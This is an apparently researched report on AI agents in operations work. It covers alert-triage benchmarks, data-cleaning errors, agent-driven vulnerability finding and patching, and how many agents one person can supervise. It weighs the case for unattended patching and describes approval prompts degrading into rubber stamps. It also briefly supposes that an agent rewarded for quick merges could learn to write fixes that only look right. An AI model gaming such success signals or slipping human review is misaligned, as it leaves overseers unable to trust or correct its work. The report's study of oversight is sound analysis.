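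Most of those 13 had the same cause. The tool could hold only one weld at a time, and the agent loaded all eight in a row before reading anything. Every reading it then took came from the eighth weld, and it answered with the first weld on the list. When the researchers allowed GPT-4.1 only one tool call per turn, it answered 60 of 60 questions correctly, compared with 25 of 60 before. Newer models mostly avoided this mistake, but the wrong answers it produces are plausible, so a reader has no reason to doubt them. Ajenifujah and colleagues point out that a short script could have answered every question. An agent checking eight servers for the earliest error would do better to call such a script than to compare the timestamps itself.

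### When real alerts are rare

Suppose a security team receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real. Its agent passes on 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 98% of the rest.

- Of the 50 real alerts, it passes on 47.5 on average and misses 2.5.
- Of the 9,950 false alerts, it dismisses 9,751 and passes on 199.

The agent classifies about 98% of alerts correctly. It still misses two or three real alerts a day, and four in five of the alerts it passes on are false (199 out of 246.5). An agent that dismissed every alert would be 99.5% accurate. The first agent would have to dismiss 99.5% of false alerts, instead of 98%, for half of the alerts it passes on to be real.

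The proportion of real alerts varies widely. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage, cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry surveys that put the figure at 40% to 45%. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one security centre where only 0.01% of network alerts, or one in 10,000, came from true attacks. At that rate, the agent in the example would pass on about 200 false alerts for every real one.

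The agent could still be very useful. If a person takes 15 minutes to check an alert, checking 10,000 alerts a day would take 2,500 hours, the work of more than 300 people. Checking only the alerts the agent passes on would take about eight people.

Whether the agent is worth using depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Compared with dismissing every alert, it catches 47.5 real alerts but raises 199 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed attack is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with people checking every alert without error, it saves 9,751 checks but misses 2.5 attacks. That is worthwhile only if catching one more attack is worth less than about 3,900 checks, or 975 hours of work. Preventing a serious break-in can easily be worth more, but few teams could check every alert anyway.

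*SIR-Bench*, a test from Amazon Web Services (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), scores agents on detecting attacks and rejecting false alarms, and gives detection nine times the weight. A missed attack leaves an intruder with access, whereas a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. Begimher and colleagues argue that an agent that wrongly raises an alarm was probably being cautious about unclear evidence, while one that wrongly dismisses an attack probably didn't investigate properly.

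### Tests on security alerts

Many published accuracy figures come from tests with a far higher proportion of attacks than a real queue. In *SIR-Bench*, 475 of the 794 cases were attacks, which Begimher and colleagues recreated in cloud accounts from patterns in past incidents. Amazon's own agent caught 97.1% of them and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Their estimates for human analysts are 85–90% and 70–80%, but these come from operational records, not the same cases. The agent did worst on harmless activity that resembled malicious files, rejecting fewer than half of those false alarms. The logs recorded little of what happened inside the machines.

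*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of 100 alerts, half of which were real. It scored a similar 97.1% on a second set of 35 alerts, but missed one of the only five real alerts in that set.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two US universities and Google, provides the most informative test of dismissals. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working security system. Agents investigated 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and had to decide for themselves what to search for. The researchers compared five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1.

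The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then answered, missed the fewest and cost the least. Two designs had the agent review its own decision, which made both less accurate. In one, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and in the other it corrected 25 but reversed 132.

Empty searches explain a large part of the missed attacks. One design, which used each result to choose the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong place or the wrong hour. A team that looked only at overall accuracy could easily overlook this problem, because dismissing harmless alerts was correct whether or not the searches found anything.

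The researchers then built a system that treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. To dismiss an alert, the system needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a complete enough search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

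This improvement has two caveats. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, 50 of 54, using less than a fifth of the tokens. The extra agents only reduced false alarms, from five to one, so the better detection seems to come from how the first agent gathers and records evidence. The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that passed on everything from those two rules would have beaten the full system, but nobody could have known that in advance. The system also did well on a second staged attack, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts among 337.

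The table applies the measured rates to the queue of 10,000 alerts with 50 real ones.

| | Real alerts caught | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts missed per day | False alerts passed on per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the example | 95% | 98% | 2.5 | 199 |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 97.1% | 73.4% | 1.5 | about 2,650 |
| Human analysts, as estimated by Begimher and colleagues | 85–90% | 70–80% | 5–7.5 | about 2,000–3,000 |
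| Simplest GPT-4.1 design (Tsegai and colleagues) | 59.6% | 99.9% | 20 | about 10 |
| Redesigned system (Tsegai and colleagues) | 96.9% | 98.8% | 1.5 | about 120 |

The tests used different alerts, so the rows aren't a ranking. Begimher and colleagues designed their false alarms to look suspicious, so Amazon's agent would presumably dismiss more of an ordinary queue. But the table shows how much the number of false alarms depends on small differences in the second column. A team can estimate its own rates only by having people check some of the alerts its agents dismissed.

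### Finding the whole attack

Once an alert turns out to be real, someone has to establish what else the attacker did. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the vendor Legion Security with 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. Agents running on GPT-5.5 found 82% to 88% of the attacker's traces, such as internet addresses and domains, but only 61% to 72% of the traces they reported were genuine. Tripling the suspicious but harmless activity made little difference. The agents did worse when there was no sharp anomaly to follow. When an employee downloaded files in bulk before resigning, using a valid password throughout, the agents' reports contained 52% to 72% of the expected findings.

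Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on ten reconstructed intrusions, each with up to seven versions of the logs. They worked out which records would prove each of the attacker's actions. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could prove, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. The best result they highlight is from GPT-6 Astra, which retrieved enough for 80.3% when it had the full logs. Newer models may close much of the gap in searching. The gap in reporting matters to people who decide from a summary, as Kiro's engineers do, because they won't see evidence that the agent found but left out.

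One run also illustrates why STCLab's runbooks list missing logs. With all logs available, an agent found the records showing which program had created a malicious file. Without the network and web logs, the agent still had access to those records, but it queried the missing web log and never found them.

### Sorting and correcting records

Cleaning data resembles triage, since the agent must decide which records are wrong and what to do about each. Unlike in triage, the agent often writes the correction itself. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that agent-based systems lack effective safeguards against accumulating errors and invented corrections.

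Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested whether models repair a record using evidence in the table or general knowledge from their training. They took public tables with known errors, including one of US hospitals, and replaced the real names, places and identifiers with invented ones, keeping the errors in the same positions. They then had eight models try to correct both versions.

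On the original hospital table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.88 out of 1 for repairing names, addresses and similar fields. Its score fell to 0.50 with invented names made of English words and to 0.16 with names made of meaningless syllables. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell less, from 0.94 to 0.62. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because no one can restore a damaged random phone number without another copy of it. But that can't explain the results on film records, where some entries gave three consecutive years instead of one and the middle year was correct 88% of the time. DeepSeek chose the correct year for 91% of the real films but only 18% of those with invented English names, although the years were the same.

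Most companies' customers and suppliers resemble the invented names more than famous films, so scores on public tables probably overstate how well a model would repair private records. The models were better at finding errors than at fixing them. On the hospital table with syllable names, DeepSeek scored 0.73 for detecting errors and 0.16 for repairing them in the same fields. This is a good reason to let agents flag suspect records and leave the correction to a person or a lookup in a trusted source. Simple formatting faults are an exception, since seven of the eight models did not do significantly worse with syllable names when the task was to separate a state from a city name or remove a stray percentage sign.

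Models can also overwrite correct records with familiar facts. In another test, Yang and colleagues listed well-known films under a different director from the real one, and the models were supposed to leave those entries alone. Under the standard instructions, the four commercial models changed 68% to 100% of the entries to the real director. Explicitly telling them to rely on the table reduced this to between 0% and 40%. A company could have the same problem if its records deliberately differ from public information, for example when a well-known firm wants its invoices sent somewhere other than its headquarters.

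The models worked from short extracts with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and they couldn't look anything up. An agent with access to the full database could do better, particularly where the same customer appears in several records. In a separate test, a program-writing system that could see whole tables still scored high on the hospital data after the names changed.

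## Security patching, from finding a flaw to changing a live system

Many security flaws, too, have been found but not yet fixed. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them.

Suppose an online shop has a flaw that lets any customer open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Removing the flaw takes eight stages.

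| Stage | What agents do | What proves success | Where a person usually stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Search the code for possible flaws | Nothing yet, because a finding is only a candidate | Chooses what to scan |
| Confirm | Write a test that opens the wrong invoice in a sandbox | The test triggers the flaw | Rechecks findings before reporting them to outsiders |
| Rank | Estimate who could use the flaw and what they would gain | People who know the system agree | Corrects the severity |
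| Write or select the fix | Add an ownership check, or choose a supplier's new version | The change removes the cause | Usually absent |
| Test | Run the existing tests and the new one | The new test fails before the fix and passes after it, and the others still pass | Usually absent |
| Merge | Open a pull request | The project accepts the change | Approves it |
| Deploy | Little so far, as ordinary release software does most of it | Every affected machine runs the new version | Starts or watches the release |
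| Check | Rescan the system and repeat the test | The flaw is gone and the shop still works | Deals with whatever remains |

### Finding and confirming

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* shows how few findings survive checking. The company's security researchers ran agents over 40 code repositories, mostly web applications with many users. The agents split each application into components, recorded each component's purpose and where outsiders could send it data, and then suggested 1,003 flaws the components might have. A later run with an empty context window compared each suggestion with the code and kept 139, or 91 after GitHub removed duplicates.

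People checked all 91 findings by hand. They couldn't reproduce 20, judged 52 too minor, and considered the other 19 serious enough to report. The 20 false alarms all pointed to real code, but the agents had missed a protection elsewhere, such as one built into web browsers or one of several login checks.

The web hosting company Vercel estimates a similar false-positive rate of roughly 10–20% for its own scanner in *Introducing deepsec*. An ordinary text search picks out sensitive files, agents investigate them, and another agent run rechecks the results. Scans of Vercel's own code routinely use more than 1,000 sandboxes at once. But the false-positive rate is a poor guide to how much of the output is useful. GitHub's rate was 22%, yet 79% of the findings its researchers checked weren't worth reporting, because most of the real flaws hardly mattered.

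A working test is better evidence than a second opinion from a model. tl;dr sec's *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals*, a newsletter issue, summarises how Ramp fixed roughly 100 security issues in six days. A coordinating agent started one detector for each type of flaw, and a manager agent challenged the detectors' findings, which cut false positives by about 40% in a sample. Because Ramp had trouble reproducing complicated flaws on a running copy of its product, a validating agent instead wrote a test for each flaw that would pass only if the application was secure. A fixing agent then changed the code until the test passed. Ramp credits the work to "0 humans" in its own title, but the newsletter describes the process only up to the fix, so it's unclear from the newsletter who merged the changes.

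Shopify, which runs software for online shops, describes its strict rules for such tests in *Building an agentic harness that outlasts the model*. An agent verifying a flaw like the one in the invoice example must create data for two separate merchants, go through the application's public interface as far as possible, and extract something that matters from the wrong account. A flaw that exposes only an ID number counts as low severity. The verifier runs on a different model from the agent that found the candidate, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. In one audit, a model produced more than 30 candidates, and none proved to be a serious flaw.

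Shopify's agents search separate parts of the code for flaws in parallel, but its verifiers run one at a time because their tests would otherwise conflict over databases and network ports. Adding agents therefore speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up confirming them.

Over about six weeks, Shopify ran thousands of scans and produced more than 300 findings, two of them critical. It has fully scanned over 80 applications, at $50 to $300 each. Later scans cover only what has changed and cost $5 to $50 each. At those prices, 80 full scans would cost $4,000 to $24,000 and 2,000 smaller scans would cost $10,000 to $100,000, so most of the spending probably goes to scanning changes. Shopify estimates that the findings are worth over $400,000, based on what it would have paid outside researchers for them. The scan prices don't include its developers' time.

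Cursor also has security agents review code changes as they come in. McPeak's *Securing our codebase with autonomous agents* reports that they review more than 3,000 changes a week and have caught over 200 flaws. At first, the agents' comments went to a private channel for the security team. Once the team trusted the agents, it let them comment directly on changes, and later block changes. McPeak gives no false-positive rate, which would be useful to know because the agents can stop engineers' work. Several agents review each change and may describe the same flaw in different words, so a small model identifies duplicate findings.

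The Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026) reports a similar experience with the Ethereum network's software. The Foundation's agents found real bugs, including one that let an outsider remotely crash part of that software, but the title emphasizes sorting the findings.

### Ranking

Models tend to overrate the severity of the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives the results of human reviews, mostly by outside security firms, of 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

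Severity is hard to judge partly because the code doesn't show everything that determines it. The invoice flaw is urgent in a public shop and much less so in a test copy with invented customers. TRM Labs, which makes software for tracing cryptocurrency, gives its agents some of this context. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI* (Jessurun, Franklin and May, 2025) lists whether there is a public exploit (a working method of using the flaw), how important the affected service is and whether outsiders can reach it over the internet. Cursor's agent for outdated libraries checks whether the program can reach the flawed part of the library.

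GitHub added an agent step to filter out minor flaws. The step removed about half of the low-severity findings, but it also marked as minor a couple of borderline flaws that GitHub had thought worth reporting.

### Writing and testing the fix

TRM Labs finds more than 100 critical flaws a month across over 150 repositories. Its scanners send each flaw to an agent, which edits a copy of the code in a sandbox. Ordinary software then creates the pull request. TRM separated these steps because when the agent handled both, it often opened a new pull request for each file.

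The company describes this as "zero human intervention", but that applies only to producing the pull request, which a reviewer can still reject. The company's figures of fixing flaws in under 24 hours and handling at least 80% of common ones automatically were targets, not results, when Jessurun and colleagues wrote in August 2025.

TRM stores the outcome of each pull request and uses past successes as examples in later prompts. It counts a merge within 24 hours and a lack of change requests as two signs of success. Reviewers may also merge a bad patch quickly, so this could teach the agent to write fixes that only look right. Such fixes are less likely to meet TRM's other signs of success, which are passing tests and a clean security scan.

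Google's CodeMender, an agent that writes security fixes, starts from stronger evidence. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains how Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds open-source programs malformed input until they crash. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so there are almost no false positives. A patch has to compile, stop the crash and pass the program's functional tests. Google's engineers then review each patch before sending it on, a step they describe as temporary for the trial phase. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, where a crash gives a clear signal. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), a version for companies handles other kinds of flaw by building an exploit in a sandbox. Another model judges whether the fix would disrupt the application, and developers approve every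 patch.

A patch can pass such checks and still be wrong. In the invoice example, the agent might add an ownership check to the web page. The new test would pass because the second customer can no longer open the invoice there, but invoices would still be exposed through the shop's phone app if it fetches them through a different part of the code. The agent could also make the check so strict that the shop's accountants can't open any invoices. The existing tests would catch this only if one of them covered accountants' access.

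Ramp's method depends particularly on how broad the test is, because the fixing agent works towards that test. If the test covers only the web page, the fix probably will too. Two remedies are to hide some tests from the fixing agent and to have a separate agent search for the same mistake elsewhere. Shopify's use of different models for finding and verifying should also help, but it doesn't guarantee that the test is broad enough.

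There is little public evidence on how often these failures happen. Shopify says that fixes from its early general-purpose security agents were often incorrect, and that it got better results from agents that each looked for one type of flaw. But Shopify, Cursor and TRM Labs don't report how many merged fixes later turned out to be incomplete or broke something. To find out, a team would have to reopen a sample of old fixes and try to get around them.

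The Hacker News (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, including projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The projects' acceptance of these fixes is encouraging, but it reflects the work of the agent and its reviewers together. The number of patches the reviewers rejected would be a better measure of what the agent can do alone.

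### Merging, deploying and checking

At TRM Labs and Shopify, and in CodeMender, agents find flaws and write fixes unattended. Before a fix reaches production, developers at the two companies, or CodeMender's users, decide whether to merge it.

A merged fix may take a long time to reach users. Projects often maintain older versions alongside the main version of their code, and someone has to copy each fix to them. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses cases where a fix is in the main version but missing from a released one, which Nisimi calls "backport gaps". These gaps are a problem because anyone can read the fix and work out the flaw, while users on the latest release are still exposed.

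At Cursor, after someone merges a library update, the release software first applies it to a small part of the system (a canary deployment) so that faults show up before the update reaches everyone.

The last stage is easy to skip, since the ticket often closes when the project merges the fix. But even after the new version of a library is on the disk, a server may keep running the old one from memory until someone restarts it, and a check that looks only at the disk will still report success. Repeating the original test against the running system, with harmless data, is more reliable. Cursor also has an agent that checks every day whether the company's code still meets a list of security rules. Checking a rule such as "customers can open only their own invoices" could catch a later change that brings the flaw back.

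### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for securing their software. It also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). As of 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. Only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers, partly because the process lacked the capacity to report more. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly without this review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Of the 5,087 findings reported in total, 629, or about 12%, had a released fix.

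VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a much harsher conclusion from the same records. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, counts only 217 fixes. Since September, it counts just 15 new fixes and nearly 12,000 new findings. It also doubts the 94.2% figure, because Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

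Cornelißen found that the two accounts count different things. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and counts a real flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it. So 629 is the better count of fixes, but the 94.2% can't be applied to the unreviewed 83%.

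VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Since late October, they have required reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly, because so many reports were arriving from all sources. In May, Anthropic itself said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

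Sending a fix with the report saves maintainers some work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project that had opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 reports, 19 of them already closed with a fix. This public count leaves out flaws the project reported privately. More checking before the report also helps. Cornelißen, whose own small project attaches a proof to each finding, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. The project's targets and the severity of its findings may differ from Anthropic's, and this kind of checking limits how many flaws a project can report.

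Companies can move faster on their own code because they don't have to convince a volunteer in another organisation that the flaw is real, wait for that person to have time, or agree on when to publish. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

### The argument for patching unattended

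The argument for letting agents patch live systems unattended is that waiting for a reviewer makes the company less safe. It assumes that attackers now exploit flaws within hours of a fix appearing, that human review is the slow step in patching, and that a bad patch does less harm than a breach.

The evidence for the first premise supports a delay of days between disclosure and attack better than one of hours. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) covers a Google report that includes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. Security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, an attack campaign that had probably also used language models hit hundreds of organisations. Google also found attackers running a system that turns published patches into exploits with no person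 involved, so the delay may shrink further. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that even public clues to an unannounced flaw can now be enough for an agent to find it, so projects need to patch and release faster.

Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports Amazon's account that attackers' agents found and used a flaw in medical imaging software in about 11 minutes. Faster patching could not have prevented this, because the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the attackers used it before a fix existed. Most of the agents' 48-hour campaign failed.

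Most flaws also never attract an attack that anyone detects. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Attackers also learn much less from a fix when the code is private. Anyone can read a fix to a popular open-source library, but outsiders can't read the online shop's fix to its own invoice page. The first premise is therefore most convincing for widely used software that outsiders can reach over the internet.

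TRM Labs' figures give only limited support to the second premise, because they cover the whole repair, including writing the fix, and don't show how long a finished patch waits for approval. Before TRM used agents, a critical flaw took five to seven days to fix but only 30 to 60 minutes of a developer's time, so over 99% of that period was waiting. Much of the wait was presumably time in a queue, which a company can shorten by having someone on call for urgent fixes. In Project Glasswing, the slow human work is confirming findings and designing patches, so skipping the final approval would save little of that work.

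Deployment adds delay. After Amazon's report, the US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies about three days to patch the imaging software, although attackers had already used the flaw. An agent that merges a fix immediately doesn't help much if the affected machines aren't updated until the weekend.

The third premise is usually true of one bad patch on one web page, because someone can restore the old version in minutes. It is less reliable for a patch that goes to many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. A bad patch can also cause a breach if it leaves the flaw open and everyone believes it is fixed. Even when a breach would do far more harm than an outage, the breach may be much less likely to happen while the patch waits for review.

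### When review is worth the delay

All of this can go into one comparison. Review pays when

Waiting to apply a patch is worthwhile when (fall in the chance of a bad patch) × (cost of a bad patch) > (hourly chance of attack) × (hours waited) × (cost of a breach).

The hourly chance of attack is the chance, per hour, that someone successfully attacks this system through this flaw. The inputs below are illustrative, not company data. Suppose review takes 24 hours and cuts the chance of a bad patch from 2% to 1%, a bad patch costs $200,000, and a breach costs $1 million. Review then saves an average of 1% × $200,000 = $2,000. The cost of waiting depends on the flaw.

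| | Flaw under active attack | Ordinary flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack per hour | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Chance of attack over 30 days | about 30% | about 1.4% |
| Saving from review | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of waiting 24 hours | $12,000 | $480 |
| Longest wait that review justifies | 4 hours | 100 hours |

With these numbers, a company should patch the first flaw immediately if review would mean waiting a day, and have someone review the patch for the second. But review would also be worthwhile for the first flaw if a person could do it within four hours. Paying someone to be on call may therefore be a better defense against fast attackers than removing the reviewer.

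VulnCheck's count of two attacked flaws out of 442, about 0.45%, gives a rough idea of how many flaws belong in each column. Even if each flaw had been public for only a month, the rate would be 0.0006% an hour. That is well below the rate for the ordinary flaw, and it is the chance of a known attack on anyone at all. Some attacks go unnoticed, and prompt patching probably prevented others. Still, the case for unattended patching seems to apply to a small share of flaws, so ranking them correctly matters. An agent that rates nine in ten flaws high or critical would select far too many of them for unattended patching.

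The result also depends on how good the reviewer is. If a tired reviewer approves almost everything and cuts the chance of a bad patch only from 2% to 1.9%, review saves $200, which isn't worth a day's wait even for the ordinary flaw. If a fleet has put the same bad patch on hundreds of machines and an outage would cost $2 million, a careful reviewer saves $20,000, which is worth the wait even for the flaw under attack. Trying the patch on a few machines first would reduce the cost of an outage, and therefore the need for review.

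A company can also lower the hourly chance of attack while it waits. The online shop could switch off invoice downloads for a day, which would annoy some customers but leave time for a proper review. Switching off a feature is often easier to undo than a patch, particularly one that changes stored data.

A patch that fails to close a dangerous flaw can cost more than an outage, but the comparison treats the cost of a bad patch as fixed. Suppose the flaw under active attack stays open for 60 days because everyone thinks the patch worked. The chance of an attack in that time is about 51%, so the expected loss is about $510,000 instead of $200,000. If review lowers the chance of such a patch by one percentage point, it saves about $5,100 and justifies a wait of about ten hours. Repeating the original test on the live system on the day of the patch would prevent much of that loss without a reviewer,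 provided the test also covers the phone app.

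## Human approval and how many agents one person can supervise

Reviewing patches is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches enough bad ones. That depends partly on what the reviewer sees and partly on how many other decisions are waiting. Suppose a fleet of agents clears nearly full disks on several hundred servers. The company can involve a person in five ways, from fully attended to almost unattended.

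| What the person does | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | A plainly wrong command, such as one that deletes the billing database | Harm that builds up over several commands, and anything the person approves without reading |
| Approves only risky actions | A wrong deletion, if the rules class deletions as risky | A harmful action that the rules class as safe |
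| Approves the finished result | A wrong list of files to delete, before the deletion | Harm done along the way, such as a backup that fills another disk |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | A mistake that many workers repeat | Most rare mistakes, and it comes too late to prevent any |
| Responds to exceptions | A worker that stops, asks for help or sets off an alarm | A worker that deletes the wrong files and reports success |

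Approving the finished result works only if the result can exist as a draft. A pull request works this way because it changes nothing until someone merges it. People can also review several pull requests at once, as a team at OpenAI did with those from its agents, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). For a deletion, the agent has to list the files and wait for approval before deleting them.

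### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people controlling several robots call the number of robots one person can run the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. One is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The other is how much effort each interaction takes. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured both in time. For agents, their formula is:

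agents per person = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If an agent can be left alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 4, a person can check five other agents before returning to the first, and so can supervise six in total. Six is an upper limit, because the checks fill the whole 24-minute cycle and leave no time for anything else.

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told Doerrfeld (2026) in *One engineer, 50 agents* that a single engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once. If each agent could be left alone for 20 minutes, the engineer would have to check the other 49 in that time, at about 24 seconds each. If each check took four minutes instead, every agent would have to work acceptably for more than three hours between checks.

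The engineers probably do neither. On Kam's team, separate agents often plan, write, review and fix code, so 50 agents may produce far fewer than 50 results to check. Engineers also split up the work in advance so that each agent can run "with as little interruption as possible". The interview gives no error rate for this arrangement.

The formula assumes identical agents on independent tasks. According to Crandall and colleagues, one person can supervise a mixed fleet only if each agent can be left alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others. If one of the six agents needs a check after 10 minutes, the fleet is too large, because attending to the other five takes 20 minutes.

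The two times also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take more effort than the longer run saves. With agents, the extra effort often goes into reviewing the finished work. If a person can carefully read 500 lines an hour, reviewing the 8,000 lines from Conveo's 7.5-hour overnight run takes 16 hours, and the formula gives about 1.5 such runs per person.

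A team can also measure its fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. This is harder with agents, because the simple robot in their example stops when it hits an obstacle, while an agent that is mislabelling tickets looks as busy as one labelling them correctly.

### Queues and switching

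Agents don't ask for help at convenient intervals. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time to the time each check takes. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If an agent waits four minutes on average before each four-minute check, the limit in the example drops from 6 to 3.5 agents (20 ÷ 8 + 1).

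In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice problems. Even when operators had to deal only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. If the limit were six agents, a 67% reduction would leave two and a 36% reduction about four. Drones on a military mission are only a rough guide to agents clearing disks, but Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the person in the example busy 67% of the time, and five would do so 83% of the time, so four is a more realistic limit than six.

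An agent waiting at an approval gate does nothing until its supervisor responds, so the wait mostly causes delay. Waiting can do more harm with a drone, which keeps flying while its operator is busy. An agent that has gone wrong without reaching a gate is more like the drone, because it keeps acting while its supervisor is busy.

Switching between agents takes time too. Crandall and colleagues note that a person returning to a robot must first work out its state, and that its performance may keep falling in the meantime. An agent's long series of log searches probably takes longer to understand than a robot's position on a map. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) quotes a developer with up to ten agents who estimates switching tasks 100 times more often than five years ago.

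Groth, who runs a software company alone, reduced the switching by putting a lead agent in charge of each product or area of work. Another lead agent above them sends a morning summary of what needs a decision. One product had 662 pull requests merged in five days. Even working ten-hour days on nothing else, Groth would have had about four and a half minutes for each, so he can hardly have read them all closely. Other agents review the code. The drawback is that a lead agent now decides which questions reach Groth.

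How many agents one person can supervise, known as fan-out, also depends on how far that person trusts them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and their own model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between these two times grows. Operators presumably waste time on unnecessary checks if they trust the robots too little, and return too late if they trust them too much.

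### How approval wears off

The formula treats a four-minute check the same whether or not the person is paying attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise reliable machines find it hard to pay attention. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the machine's work. If the computer weighs more factors than the person can, and does so faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

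Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who no longer investigates outages will also gradually get worse at spotting a bad diagnosis, and the better the agents are, the less practice the engineer gets.

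People also tend to rely on an automated aid in place of their own checks, which psychologists call automation bias. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people using an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while people without the aid missed 3%. Similarly, an analyst who would have noticed an attack in the raw logs could miss it if a triage agent dismisses it.

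The largest recent figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

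An experiment in the August post is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

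Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had no systems of their own at stake. An engineer might look harder at a command that could erase the company's payroll records. But fatigue is a poor explanation for the result on the early prompts, where fairly fresh testers still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough by itself.

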